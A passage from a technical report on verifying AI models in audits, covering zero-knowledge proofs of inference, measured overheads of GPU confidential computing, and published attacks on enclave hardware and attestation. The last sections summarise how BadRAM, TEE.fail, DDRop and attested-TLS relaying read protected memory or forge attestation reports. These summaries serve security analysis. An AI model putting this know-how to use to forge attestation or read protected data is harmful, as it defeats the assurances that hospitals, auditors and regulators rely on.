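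How the company packages the proofs determines what a verifier learns. The simplest bundle reveals every question and answer. An auditor can then look for problems that the overall score doesn't show, such as worse accuracy for one group of patients, but a competitor can also train a copy of the model on the answers. The company can instead make a further proof that reveals only the score, which requires more computation and adds more code to audit. Both options keep the weights secret but reveal the general architecture.

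A proven score shows only that the company has some model that achieves it. To link the score to the model in use, the hospital can challenge the company to prove that one of its answers came from weights with the same hash as the scored model's. South and colleagues suggest delivering answers immediately and proving them later, or proving only those that someone challenges. A valid proof covers only the challenged answer, so the hospital would have to choose its challenges unpredictably to learn anything about the rest.

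*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from scores to training data. With its system, ZkAudit, a company can compute any function of its secret weights or training data and publish the result with a proof. An artist could learn, with proof, whether a picture was in the training set without seeing the data. ZkAudit supports such audits with proofs of the training process itself, which were demonstrated on image classifiers and simple recommender systems. The choice of function matters because one that looks for exact copies would miss a cropped picture.

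### Proving times for language models

zkLLM, a system from 2024, could prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured it at 388 seconds on Llama-2-7B. The best systems of late 2026 prove far more tokens from larger models in less time.

| System | Model and input | Hardware | Proving time |
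|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT, 2025 | GPT-2 | CPU | about 22 s |
| DeepProve, measured in 2026 | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 32 CPU threads | 526 s |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens | one H100 | about 9 s, in batches |

The zkGPT figure comes from Solberg and the DeepProve figure from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026).

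FlashProve is the most relevant of these to a company that keeps its weights secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from that model. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token, which keeps the proof manageable. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Proving took on average about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

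Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of them would reveal a company's weights, so the system currently suits openly published models. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model in Solberg's own software. An ordinary 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B processes a 4,096-token prompt in 0.46 seconds on the same GPU, and the proof takes about 200 times as long as that.

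Like Slalom, both systems replace the original model with a whole-number version, which the auditor has to test and the company has to serve. The original model has no single correct output to prove, because the order of operations on GPUs can change between runs, and the rounding can change with it. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time.

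In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to avoid the modification by proving responses from ordinary serving software, including those generated with random sampling. A proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter model Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not yet shown that this version of the system is fully zero-knowledge.

Proving only part of the inference takes much less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the server commit to all its intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveal the values along one path through the network. The client checks that path in about 12 milliseconds but would miss a change confined to neurons off it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead proves a sample of layers, and reports one run on a model with 70 billion parameters. In both designs, the server must commit before it learns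 which part to prove, because otherwise it could cheat on the rest.

### The cost of a 500-prompt benchmark

Suppose the company wants to prove its score on 500 multiple-choice questions, each with a prompt of 1,024 tokens and a one-token answer. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100:

- One prompt takes 1,024 ÷ 110 = 9.3 seconds.
- All 500 take about 4,650 seconds, or 78 minutes.
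- The commitment to the weights adds 39 minutes, for a total of just under two hours.

The proofs take up 18.78 MB each, or 9.4 GB altogether. Checking one takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, so an auditor checking them one after another would need 2.4 hours, longer than the company took to make them. Checking 24 at once, with one thread each, would be much faster.

South and colleagues' system would have needed 16 days on one machine for 500 one-token answers from nanoGPT, which has less than a millionth of Maverick's parameters.

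Written answers would require many more FlashProve proofs because, as Solberg notes, each proof checks only one token by default, the model's top choice after the given text. If each answer ran to 200 tokens, the benchmark would need 100,000 proofs and almost 11 days. FlashProve can cover every token of a reply in one proof, but this option accepts tokens that were not the model's top choice. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random sampling and the point where the model stopped. At 4,096 tokens per question, 500 proofs would take about 13 hours and cost $32, but only for a model whose weights are already public.

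### Secret questions and other limits

The zero-knowledge property limits what someone can learn from the proof, but it hides nothing from the prover, which needs the weights and the input to run the model. If a company generates its proofs on a rented machine, the cloud operator can read both.

The auditor's secret questions are also exposed. South and colleagues' design hides private benchmark questions from the public, but not from the company that runs the model on them. Kang (2026) notes in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that safety auditors with private benchmarks currently trust the inference provider with their data, often because it promises not to keep it.

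The commitment lets the auditor use secret questions once. The company commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the questions, so it cannot train the committed model on them. It could train its next model on them, so the auditor would need new questions for every audit.

To reuse its questions, the auditor has to hide them from the company. Encrypted inference could hide them, and *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) argues that hiding the input from the server can also reduce the overhead of checking the server's work. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) uses private information retrieval, which lets an auditor look up entries in a committed database without revealing which ones. That could work for a model with a limited list of possible inputs, but nobody can list every prompt a hospital might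 send to a language model. Attestable audits hide the questions by running the test inside an enclave.

A valid proof also doesn't rule out that the company trained its model on the test.

### Attestation in place of a proof

An enclave can produce similar evidence with far less computation. In 2024, Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing Proofs*, proposed using an attestation report where one would otherwise use a zero-knowledge proof. Applied to the company's benchmark, the proposal works as follows:

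1. The company and the regulator agree on a program that tests a claim, such as "the weights with this hash score at least 80 per cent on this test".
2. The company starts the program in an enclave with the claim already in its memory, so the measurement covers both.
3. The company supplies the secret weights, and the program runs the test.
4. If the claim is true, the program requests an attestation report, which serves as the proof. If it is false, the program requests nothing.

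The regulator verifies the report in the usual way and checks that the measurement covers the right claim. The report reveals nothing else about the weights because the hardware took the measurement before the weights were loaded.

Russinovich and colleagues put the overhead of recent enclaves at less than 10 per cent, compared with several orders of magnitude for zero-knowledge proofs. FlashProve has since reduced the overhead of proofs to less than a factor of 100, which is still far higher than that of enclaves. Checking is also faster with enclaves. A laptop can verify a compressed report from an AMD chip, which is about 640 bytes, in 13 milliseconds.

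An enclave can also combine secrets from several parties, whereas a zero-knowledge prover has to see them all. But the regulator has to trust the enclave hardware's design, manufacture, supply chain and operation. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. If the error goes undetected, the enclave may sign a false result, whereas a zero-knowledge proof with the same error would fail verification. They suggest accepting reports only from up-to-date chips in a trusted data centre, which reduces the risk but means the regulator must trust the data centre too.

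Zero-knowledge proofs also require some trust. South and colleagues' system relies on public parameters, and anyone who kept the secret numbers used to create them could forge proofs. FlashProve's developers used a proof assistant to verify that its protocol is sound, but according to Pogorelec, they do not guarantee that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match. With either method, someone must also check that the program or the constraints describe the right test.

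*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence must rest on cryptography alone, and enclaves where the parties are willing to trust the hardware. By that standard, the company could reasonably spend two hours proving a score on a public test, while an enclave would better suit the hospital's daily queries.

The two kinds of evidence also differ in how reliable they remain over time. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key next year can forge a report dated today that a regulator could not tell from a genuine one. Publishing each report in a transparency log when it is made would show which reports existed before the key leaked.

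## Measured costs of confidential computing on GPUs

An attestation report can replace a proof only if the enclave runs the model at a useful speed. For a large language model, that requires a GPU, which Slalom and its successors had to treat as untrusted. In 2023 NVIDIA released a confidential mode for its H100 that brings the GPU inside the enclave. In benchmarks since then, the effect has ranged from no measurable slowdown to more than double the usual time per token. The GPU computes almost as fast in this mode as without it, so the slowdown depends mainly on how often it has to exchange data with the CPU or other GPUs.

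### How the GPU joins the enclave

In GPU confidential mode, the company's program runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The GPU cannot read that machine's encrypted memory, so a patient record reaches the GPU by a detour:

1. The virtual machine encrypts the record and puts the ciphertext in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that the cloud operator can read.
2. The GPU fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into its own memory, using a key it agreed with the virtual machine at startup.
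3. The GPU runs the model and returns the answer by the same route.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that the GPU uses a hardware firewall instead of encryption to protect data in its own memory from the rest of the machine, so it can read the weights at nearly full speed.

The hospital now has to check both the processor and the GPU. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the GPU signs its own attestation report, which a verifier checks alongside the processor's. The verifier uses NVIDIA's certificates and published reference values to check the GPU's report. The company that owns the model releases the key to its weights only if both reports pass, so everyone involved must trust NVIDIA as well as Intel or AMD.

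Attesting both chips took 1.16 seconds in Schambach and colleagues' test, but they had to skip some of the checks, partly because their processor was a pre-production model. Attestation normally happens once, at startup, so it does not slow down individual requests.

### Several GPUs in one enclave

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, but NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode places eight H100 or H200 GPUs, and the four switches connecting them, in a single confidential virtual machine. The links between the GPUs remain unencrypted, so one customer has to take the whole group. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeats an older claim that GPU confidential mode does not support work spread over several GPUs, and concludes that the mode is better suited to checks on a single GPU. The claim was already out of date when the paper appeared in April 2026, because NVIDIA had introduced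 Protected PCIe by then.

The H100 and H200 belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Its successor, Blackwell, can encrypt the links. The NVIDIA release notes for driver version 580 still listed Blackwell support for single GPUs only, but NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes support for up to eight GPUs on B200 and B300 servers. The operator can assign them to customers in groups of one, two, four or eight. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines side by side on a B300 server. Each had two GPUs and could detect only those two.

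Attestation does not yet cover the software that forms the groups and decides how data travels between GPUs. This software runs outside the virtual machine, and Yin and Wang note that a customer has no way to verify it.

### Where the time goes

Computation on the GPU takes almost exactly as long in confidential mode as it does in normal mode. On a B300, Yin and Wang ran 96,000 matrix multiplications in a row without involving the processor. The multiplications took 7,038 milliseconds in confidential mode and 7,029 in normal mode. Copying data from the processor to the GPU was about five times slower in confidential mode, at 11.3 GB per second instead of 55.5.

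Slow copying matters less for generating text than it might seem, because only a few kilobytes cross the link per token. Small fixed delays matter more. A model generates text in steps, each of which produces one token for every request in the batch, and at every step the processor sends the GPU a series of commands. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that a command took 3.45 microseconds on an unprotected B200 and 15.7 in confidential mode, a difference of 12.25. They estimate that vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, issued about 185 commands per step when running Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters:

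185 × 12.25 microseconds = 2.27 milliseconds

This delay is the same however many requests share the step. A larger batch makes the step longer, so the delay becomes a smaller part of it. The first row of the table shows Asad and Grunseid's measurements, and the other two rows use assumed step times to show the effect.

| Requests in the batch | Step without protection | Step with protection | Tokens per second without | Tokens per second with | Throughput lost |
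|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.51 ms | 6.79 ms | 1,772 | 1,179 | 33% |
| 64 | 15 ms | 17.27 ms | 4,267 | 3,706 | 13% |
| 256 | 40 ms | 42.27 ms | 6,400 | 6,056 | 5% |

Software can also send fewer commands by recording a sequence of them as a "CUDA graph", which an NVIDIA GPU can replay on a single instruction. In a test program that imitated a language model, recording the whole step as one graph reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. vLLM records each step in pieces, with a break at every attention layer, so it still sends many commands.

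Another delay comes at the end of each step, when the serving software copies the chosen tokens from the GPU to the processor. The software normally requests this copy and prepares the next step while it waits. In confidential mode, the request blocks until the copy has passed through the bounce buffer, leaving the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid observed this with SGLang, another serving program. With 64 simultaneous requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second and GPU utilisation from 74 to 57 per cent.

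The two studies disagree about which delay matters most in vLLM. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to the number of commands, but they calculated their figure of 185 from the measured slowdown. They say it matches the number of pieces in vLLM's step but don't show a separate count. Yin and Wang ruled out the commands in their own tests on a B300 and traced almost the whole slowdown to six small copies per step. Each copy took about 1.4 milliseconds instead of 0.03, so together they add roughly 8 milliseconds, close to the 8.7 observed. Different GPUs, models and versions of vLLM may account for the disagreement. Under either explanation, the remedy is to communicate with the GPU less often and to avoid making the main program wait.

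### Comparing the benchmarks

Many of the people who have measured these costs work for companies that sell confidential computing. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) was written mostly by people at Phala, where Yin and Wang work. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. Verma and Drean, who wrote *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), work at Tinfoil, which serves all its models from enclaves. Some of Schambach's co-authors work at Scontain, whose software their system uses.

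Three other papers come from groups with less obvious commercial interests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) comes from ETH Zurich, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) from the University of Murcia and IBM Research, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) from Anonym, which Mozilla owns.

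The studies also calculate losses differently. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues report that throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher without protection, so protection reduced throughput by 31 to 41 per cent. Wang and colleagues use the same calculation but call the results, 17.7 and 21.1 per cent, drops, when the actual drops were 15.0 and 17.5 per cent. Schambach and colleagues' overheads of 35.0 to 62.8 per cent probably use this calculation too, because the delay between tokens rose by a similar 35.2 to 73.9 per cent in the same tests. The table converts all losses to a share of unprotected throughput.

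| Study | Hardware | Model and conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | one H100 | three models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, one request at a time | 0 to 7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | one H200 | the same | 2 to 9% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | various batch sizes and prompt lengths | 4 to 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, requests at a fixed rate | 15 and 17% |
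| Schambach and colleagues | one H200 | Llama-3.1-8B in 8-bit form, batches of 1 to 64 | about 26 to 39% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | one H100 | three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, taking turns | 31 to 41% |
| Yin and Wang | one B300 | five models, stock vLLM | 1 to 28% |
| Asad and Grunseid | one B200 | Qwen3-8B, stock SGLang | 34 to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned SGLang, long answers | 1.5 to 3.6% |
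| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned SGLang | 1 to 7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, stock vLLM | 30 to 57% |

Companies that sell confidential computing also report unfavorable figures, and Tinfoil's are among the worst in the table. But the low figures for Blackwell come only from companies with a commercial interest in the results. The low figures for Hopper have better support, because Chrapek and colleagues found much the same range as Zhu and colleagues.

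### Why results on the same GPUs differ

Zhu and colleagues report an overhead below 7 per cent for most typical queries, falling almost to zero for the largest model. Their throughput figures fit a nearly fixed delay per token. On the H100, protection added 0.56 milliseconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.69 for the 14-billion one. The 70-billion model took about 400 milliseconds per token even without protection, because the researchers had compressed it to fit on one GPU using a method that made it very slow, so an extra half a millisecond would be negligible. The near-zero overhead therefore applies to an unusually slow server, and the percentage would be higher if the same model ran faster. The delay was less consistent on the H200, where protection added 5.6 milliseconds per token for the 70-billion model.

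Schambach and colleagues' larger losses fit the same explanation, since a small 8-bit model on a fast GPU has very short steps. They also used an early version of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's serving software. Verma and Drean measured overheads as low as about 1 per cent with a later version that NVIDIA had adapted for confidential mode. Schambach and colleagues' own system, EnclaveX, added no measurable overhead to these losses. It attests the program as well as the virtual machine, because an administrator of the cloud's management software could otherwise open a session inside the machine and read its data. Attesting the program took about 15 milliseconds at startup.

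In tests by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, confidential mode delayed answers because models took much longer to load. Their single H100 served three models but could hold only one at a time. With a deadline of 40 seconds, it answered about 50 per cent of requests on time, compared with 70 per cent without protection. Once a model was loaded, requests ran at the same rate with or without protection, so a hospital that used one model all day would not see this loss.

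Better software can recover much of the time lost in loading a model. Yin and Wang cut the time to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GiB model, from 287 seconds to 8.4 on a protected B300. Their abstract calls this a 34-fold slowdown, but both times come from protected machines, so the ratio compares two loading programs, not protected and unprotected loading. At the speed they measured for the encrypted link, transferring the model would take less than six seconds.

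Wang and colleagues kept one model loaded on a Google Cloud machine and still found latency 21 to 30 per cent higher with confidential computing on. Their test probably overloaded the server. Requests to Mistral-7B arrived at 10 per second, but in a separate test the unprotected machine completed only about 1.5 per second. The average wait for the first token was 280 seconds without protection, if the paper's units are right. In a queue that keeps growing, a modest loss of throughput lengthens every wait, so these latencies are a poor guide to the overhead on a server with spare capacity.

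Even so, the study shows why a company should leave some spare capacity. With 32 requests in progress, the protected machine running Qwen3-30B-A3B was at full capacity, and the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds. The median was 2.9 seconds on the unprotected machine, which still had capacity to spare.

The larger of Wang and colleagues' two models lost more, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that larger models lost less. Wang and colleagues were cautious about the reason. One likely reason is that the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. It therefore does less computation per step than Mistral-7B, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the step. Yin and Wang also found larger losses for models of this type, about 25 to 28 per cent, compared with 13 to 14 per cent for models that use all their parameters.

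### Stock and tuned software

Newer GPUs do not necessarily reduce the overhead. They compute faster, but the delays in communicating with the CPU remain and take up a larger share of each step. When Yin and Wang ran the same model and serving software on two Blackwell GPUs, confidential computing reduced performance by about 10 per cent on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and 26 per cent on the B300.

Changing one vLLM setting recovered much of this loss. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while it copies out the results of the last one, which speeds up an unprotected GPU but slows one in confidential mode. Turning this overlap off raised protected throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. That is 9 per cent below the unprotected server's 4,522 with the default setting, and 1 per cent below its 4,153 with the overlap off. The 9 per cent figure is fairer for a company deciding whether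 to turn on protection, because it compares each server at its faster setting.

Asad and Grunseid used patches that make a separate thread wait for each copy so that the main program can continue. They report losses of 34 to 39 per cent with stock SGLang and under 1 per cent in most tests with the patches. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the stock figures come from a model with 8 billion parameters and the patched ones from a model with 72 billion, whose longer steps would hide some of the delay even without the patches. In the paper's one direct comparison, the patches reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds and matched the unprotected speed. The patches therefore seem to remove most of the loss on a single GPU.

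In NVIDIA's own tests, protected GPUs reached 92.5 to 99 per cent of unprotected performance, although the company advertises 98 per cent. The lowest result came at 128 simultaneous requests, with prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each. The unprotected server ran without an SGLang option that speeds up communication between GPUs, and NVIDIA does not say how much faster the server would have been with it.

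### Traffic between GPUs

When several GPUs share a model, they usually have to combine partial results in every layer. Asad and Grunseid found that encrypting the links between B200s reduced their bandwidth by 11 to 18 per cent and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Batching does not remove the bandwidth loss, because the GPUs also have to send more data for a larger batch.

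Verma and Drean suspect that the delay comes mainly from fixed work in NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders cannot inspect, rather than from encryption. They measured 10 to 15 extra microseconds per exchange on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper, which does not encrypt these links. The switch between the GPUs normally saves them work by adding up their partial results, but in Blackwell's confidential mode the switch is outside the enclave and receives only ciphertext, so the GPUs have to do the additions.

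Using fewer GPUs reduces the number of exchanges. Running Kimi K2.6 with one request at a time, Verma and Drean's protected server kept 59 per cent of its throughput on four GPUs and 46 per cent on eight. With 128 requests at a time, it kept 73 per cent on four and 68 per cent on eight. Running the 229-billion-parameter MiniMax-M2.7, Asad and Grunseid's tuned server lost 1.5 per cent on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight. The four GPUs delivered 94 per cent of the throughput of the eight.

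Those low figures are for prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. With answers of 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14.4 per cent. Reading the prompt requires the GPUs to exchange a lot of data at once, and this exchange is a larger share of the total work when the answer is short. The loss would therefore probably exceed the advertised 1 to 3 per cent for an auditor's multiple-choice test with long questions and one-token answers, if the model needed several GPUs.

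Confidential computing slows training more than well-tuned inference. GPUs that train a model together have to synchronise their updates, and *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) points out that this happens more often and involves more data than sending inputs from the processor. Asad and Grunseid found that training steps on eight GPUs took 11 to 13 per cent longer with 16-bit arithmetic, for both a dense model and a tuned sparse one, and 24 per cent longer with 8-bit arithmetic for the dense model. Verma and Drean found that throughput fell by 18 to 32 per cent during fine-tuning.

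### Models that need more than one server

All these measurements used a single server with at most eight GPUs, and the inference tests used openly published models. As Ansari notes, frontier training runs use hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Nobody has published the overhead of running a frontier company's own model in confidential mode across many servers.

Results from one server may be a poor guide to the overhead in large clusters, where network cards normally move data straight into and out of GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks this, so data must go from the first GPU to its CPU, across the network to the second CPU, and then to the second GPU. Each transfer between a GPU and its CPU uses the slow encrypted path. Large services often read prompts on one group of machines and generate answers on another. This arrangement depends on moving intermediate results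 quickly between the groups, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure it.

NVIDIA's next GPU generation, Rubin, is meant to extend protection to a full rack. VentureBeat reports that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, encrypts every internal connection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance "comparable to unencrypted models" but gives no measurements. The TDISP standard would let GPUs and network cards exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine, without the bounce buffer. The processor, GPU, network card and their drivers must all support TDISP, and the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet have that support.

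## Attacks on enclave hardware and on attestation

Benchmarks of an enclave's overhead don't test whether it keeps the cloud operator out. Since late 2024, researchers have read protected memory, extracted the keys that sign attestation reports and made backdoored virtual machines pass attestation. Vendors have patched the flaws that software alone could exploit, but have mostly declined to fix those that require attaching a device to the server's memory.

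### Attacks through software

SGX was the first target. Besides the page-tracking attacks, the 2018 Foreshadow attack exploited a processor flaw to read enclave memory, including attestation keys. Intel responded with microcode updates.

Confidential virtual machines have similar weaknesses. The 2024 TDXdown attack let a hostile host run a TDX virtual machine one instruction at a time and count the instructions. Intel rated the attack's severity at 2.5 out of 10 (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*).

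In November 2026, news outlets reported two attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP. One of them, Mior, requires control of the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and an attached device such as a graphics card. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), researchers at ETH Zurich used this control to stop the chip's security processor from fully setting up the table that records who owns each memory page. The hypervisor could then turn on debugging for a protected virtual machine and read or change its memory. The attack worked in all 1,000 attempts on the one chip they tested.

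In a second test, they copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's signed reports described the harmless software. The researchers' page, *Mior* (2026), calls the attack "software-only". The label is fair for a cloud operator, whose servers often already contain graphics cards. AMD's threat model also treats the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is designed to resist this kind of attack.

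Skyfall requires only control of the hypervisor. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start, some of the machine's saved state stays in the processor's cache, where the attacker can read it. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google recovered a disk-encryption key this way, although they had modified the test machine to pause while the key was exposed.

AMD lists patches dated 12 August 2026 for both attacks. It planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December. A patch protects the hospital only once the operator installs it, so the hospital has to check the firmware version in each attestation report.

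That check is no longer reliable on one generation of AMD chips. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on EPYC Milan that extracts the secret from which the chip derives a different signing key for each firmware version. Someone with this secret can compute the key for the newest version and sign a report stating that the machine runs that version, even if it doesn't. The secret is fused into the chip, so AMD cannot replace it with an update.

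### BadRAM: two addresses for one memory cell

When a server starts, the processor reads the size of each memory module from a small chip on it. BadRAM changes the recorded size. If a 16 GB module reports 32 GB, half the addresses the processor uses have no memory of their own, so each leads to a cell that already has another address. The hardware stops the hypervisor from using the address that belongs to the hospital's virtual machine, but the hypervisor can reach the same cell through the second address.

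SecurityWeek puts the cost of the equipment for the BadRAM attack at $10. With this equipment, researchers from KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham could read and write memory that SEV-SNP was supposed to protect. They could also replace the measurement of a backdoored virtual machine with one copied from an approved machine, according to Kowatek's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack*. The hospital would then see the measurement it expected.

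*Rogue Memory* explains that Intel's TDX and server version of SGX resisted BadRAM because trusted firmware checks for duplicate addresses when the machine starts. AMD rated the severity at 5.3 out of 10 and released firmware updates. Its bulletin, *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, lists physical access as one route to the attack. If memory modules do not lock their settings, an attacker with full control of the host's software could change them without touching the server.

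A check at startup can't detect a change made afterwards. Battering RAM, an attack KU Leuven announced in 2025, exploits this with a device that costs less than €50. The device sits between the processor and older DDR4 memory and creates duplicate addresses only after the startup check has finished. The attack worked against SGX as well as SEV-SNP.

### TEE.fail: recognising encrypted data

TEE.fail, which Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed in October 2025, uses a device to record encrypted traffic between the processor and memory without changing the memory's contents. It works on DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. Chuang and colleagues built the device for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system.

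The attack works because server enclaves use deterministic encryption, which lets an observer recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. Suppose a program signs a message by reading its secret key two bits at a time and using each pair to choose one of four entries in a table. An observer who can recognise the encrypted form of each entry can tell which pair of bits the program has just read, so 128 observations reveal the whole of a 256-bit key. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature.

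The attack extracted the key that certifies attestation reports from a fully patched Intel machine to which Intel's verification service gave the highest trust status. With that key, an attacker could sign reports for SGX or TDX enclaves that did not exist. On AMD's newest servers, the attack extracted a signing key from software inside a confidential virtual machine, even when the AMD feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor was on.

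The researchers also presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. In one demonstration, a language-model application passed both the processor and GPU checks while running without enclave protection. A GPU's report can show that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere, but the verifier relies on attested software on the processor's side to establish that this GPU is handling the hospital's records. Forging the processor's report can therefore be enough to misuse a genuine GPU report, so the two reports are not independent safeguards.

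Intel told researchers that it cannot repair the memory encryption in existing chips with a microcode update. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD says it plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP's threat model excludes physical attacks.

### DDRop: old data in place of new

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, which describes an attack using a device built from $159 of parts. The device makes the memory discard selected writes without the processor detecting it. An attacker who already controls the host's software needs one brief visit to install the device and can do everything else remotely.

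If trusted firmware writes "no access" to a cell that held "full access" and the write disappears, the old value remains. It still decrypts correctly because the processor encrypted it earlier with the same key. Large server enclaves lack freshness, the assurance that a value is the latest one written. A month before DDRop appeared, however, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware detects replayed memory.

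On Intel TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to gain access to any physical address, with two results:

- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its unencrypted memory and restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, so five attempts would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. This worked only in TDX's default integrity mode.
- They replaced the measurement of their own backdoored virtual machine with that of a legitimate one. The TDX firmware then produced a valid report for it. This also worked in TDX's stronger, optional mode.

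The second result is worse for the hospital because a stricter setting doesn't prevent it. DDRop also affects the server version of SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, but De Meulemeester and colleagues describe forged reports only for TDX. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas earlier attacks only read data.

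### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

An attacker can also defeat attestation without forging anything. Many services place the report inside TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, so that one exchange both identifies the enclave and sets up the encrypted channel. The danger is that the report and the channel may belong to different machines:

1. The hospital tries to connect to the enclave, but an attacker diverts the connection to another machine. The hospital sends its usual random number.
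2. The attacker passes the number to the genuine enclave.
3. The enclave returns a genuine report containing the number.
4. The attacker forwards the report. The hospital finds nothing wrong with it and sends its records to the attacker's machine.

Sardar and colleagues analysed seven ways of tying the report to the connection during this initial exchange, the TLS "handshake". Using ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, they found that none prevented relaying. They say the basic mistake is binding the report to a server whose identity the client has not yet confirmed.

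The conditions for an attack depend on what the attestation report is bound to. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta's Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp, as binding the report only to the client's random number. In the paper's model, an attacker can relay that number. Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems' Contrast also bind the report to the server's public key, so an attacker first needs the matching private key. Vulners' entry *CVE-2026-33697* specifies this condition for Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. A bug could leak the private key, or an administrator could hold a copy because the key was supplied from outside the enclave.

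Cocos AI and Edgeless Systems published security advisories in March and July 2026. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived a vulnerable test implementation, and a proposed internet standard was withdrawn by its drafters. The disclosure timeline that Sardar and colleagues published in August lists no acknowledgement from Meta.

Sardar and colleagues compare the flaw's severity score of 7.5 with lower scores for hardware attacks and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are weak evidence for this ranking. TEE.fail lets an attacker forge reports for any software, but it has no score because the vendors exclude physical attacks. Protocol flaws are also easier to repair than chip flaws. Sardar and colleagues favour requesting the report after the handshake, when client and server already share a secret that the enclave can bind the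 report to. Van Lare (2026), an executive at the confidential-computing company Anjuna, argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the flaw lies in the binding and not in the hardware. Anjuna sells an alternative, but the formal analysis supports him on this point.

### The dispute over physical access

Vendors have drawn a fairly consistent line between the hardware and software attacks.

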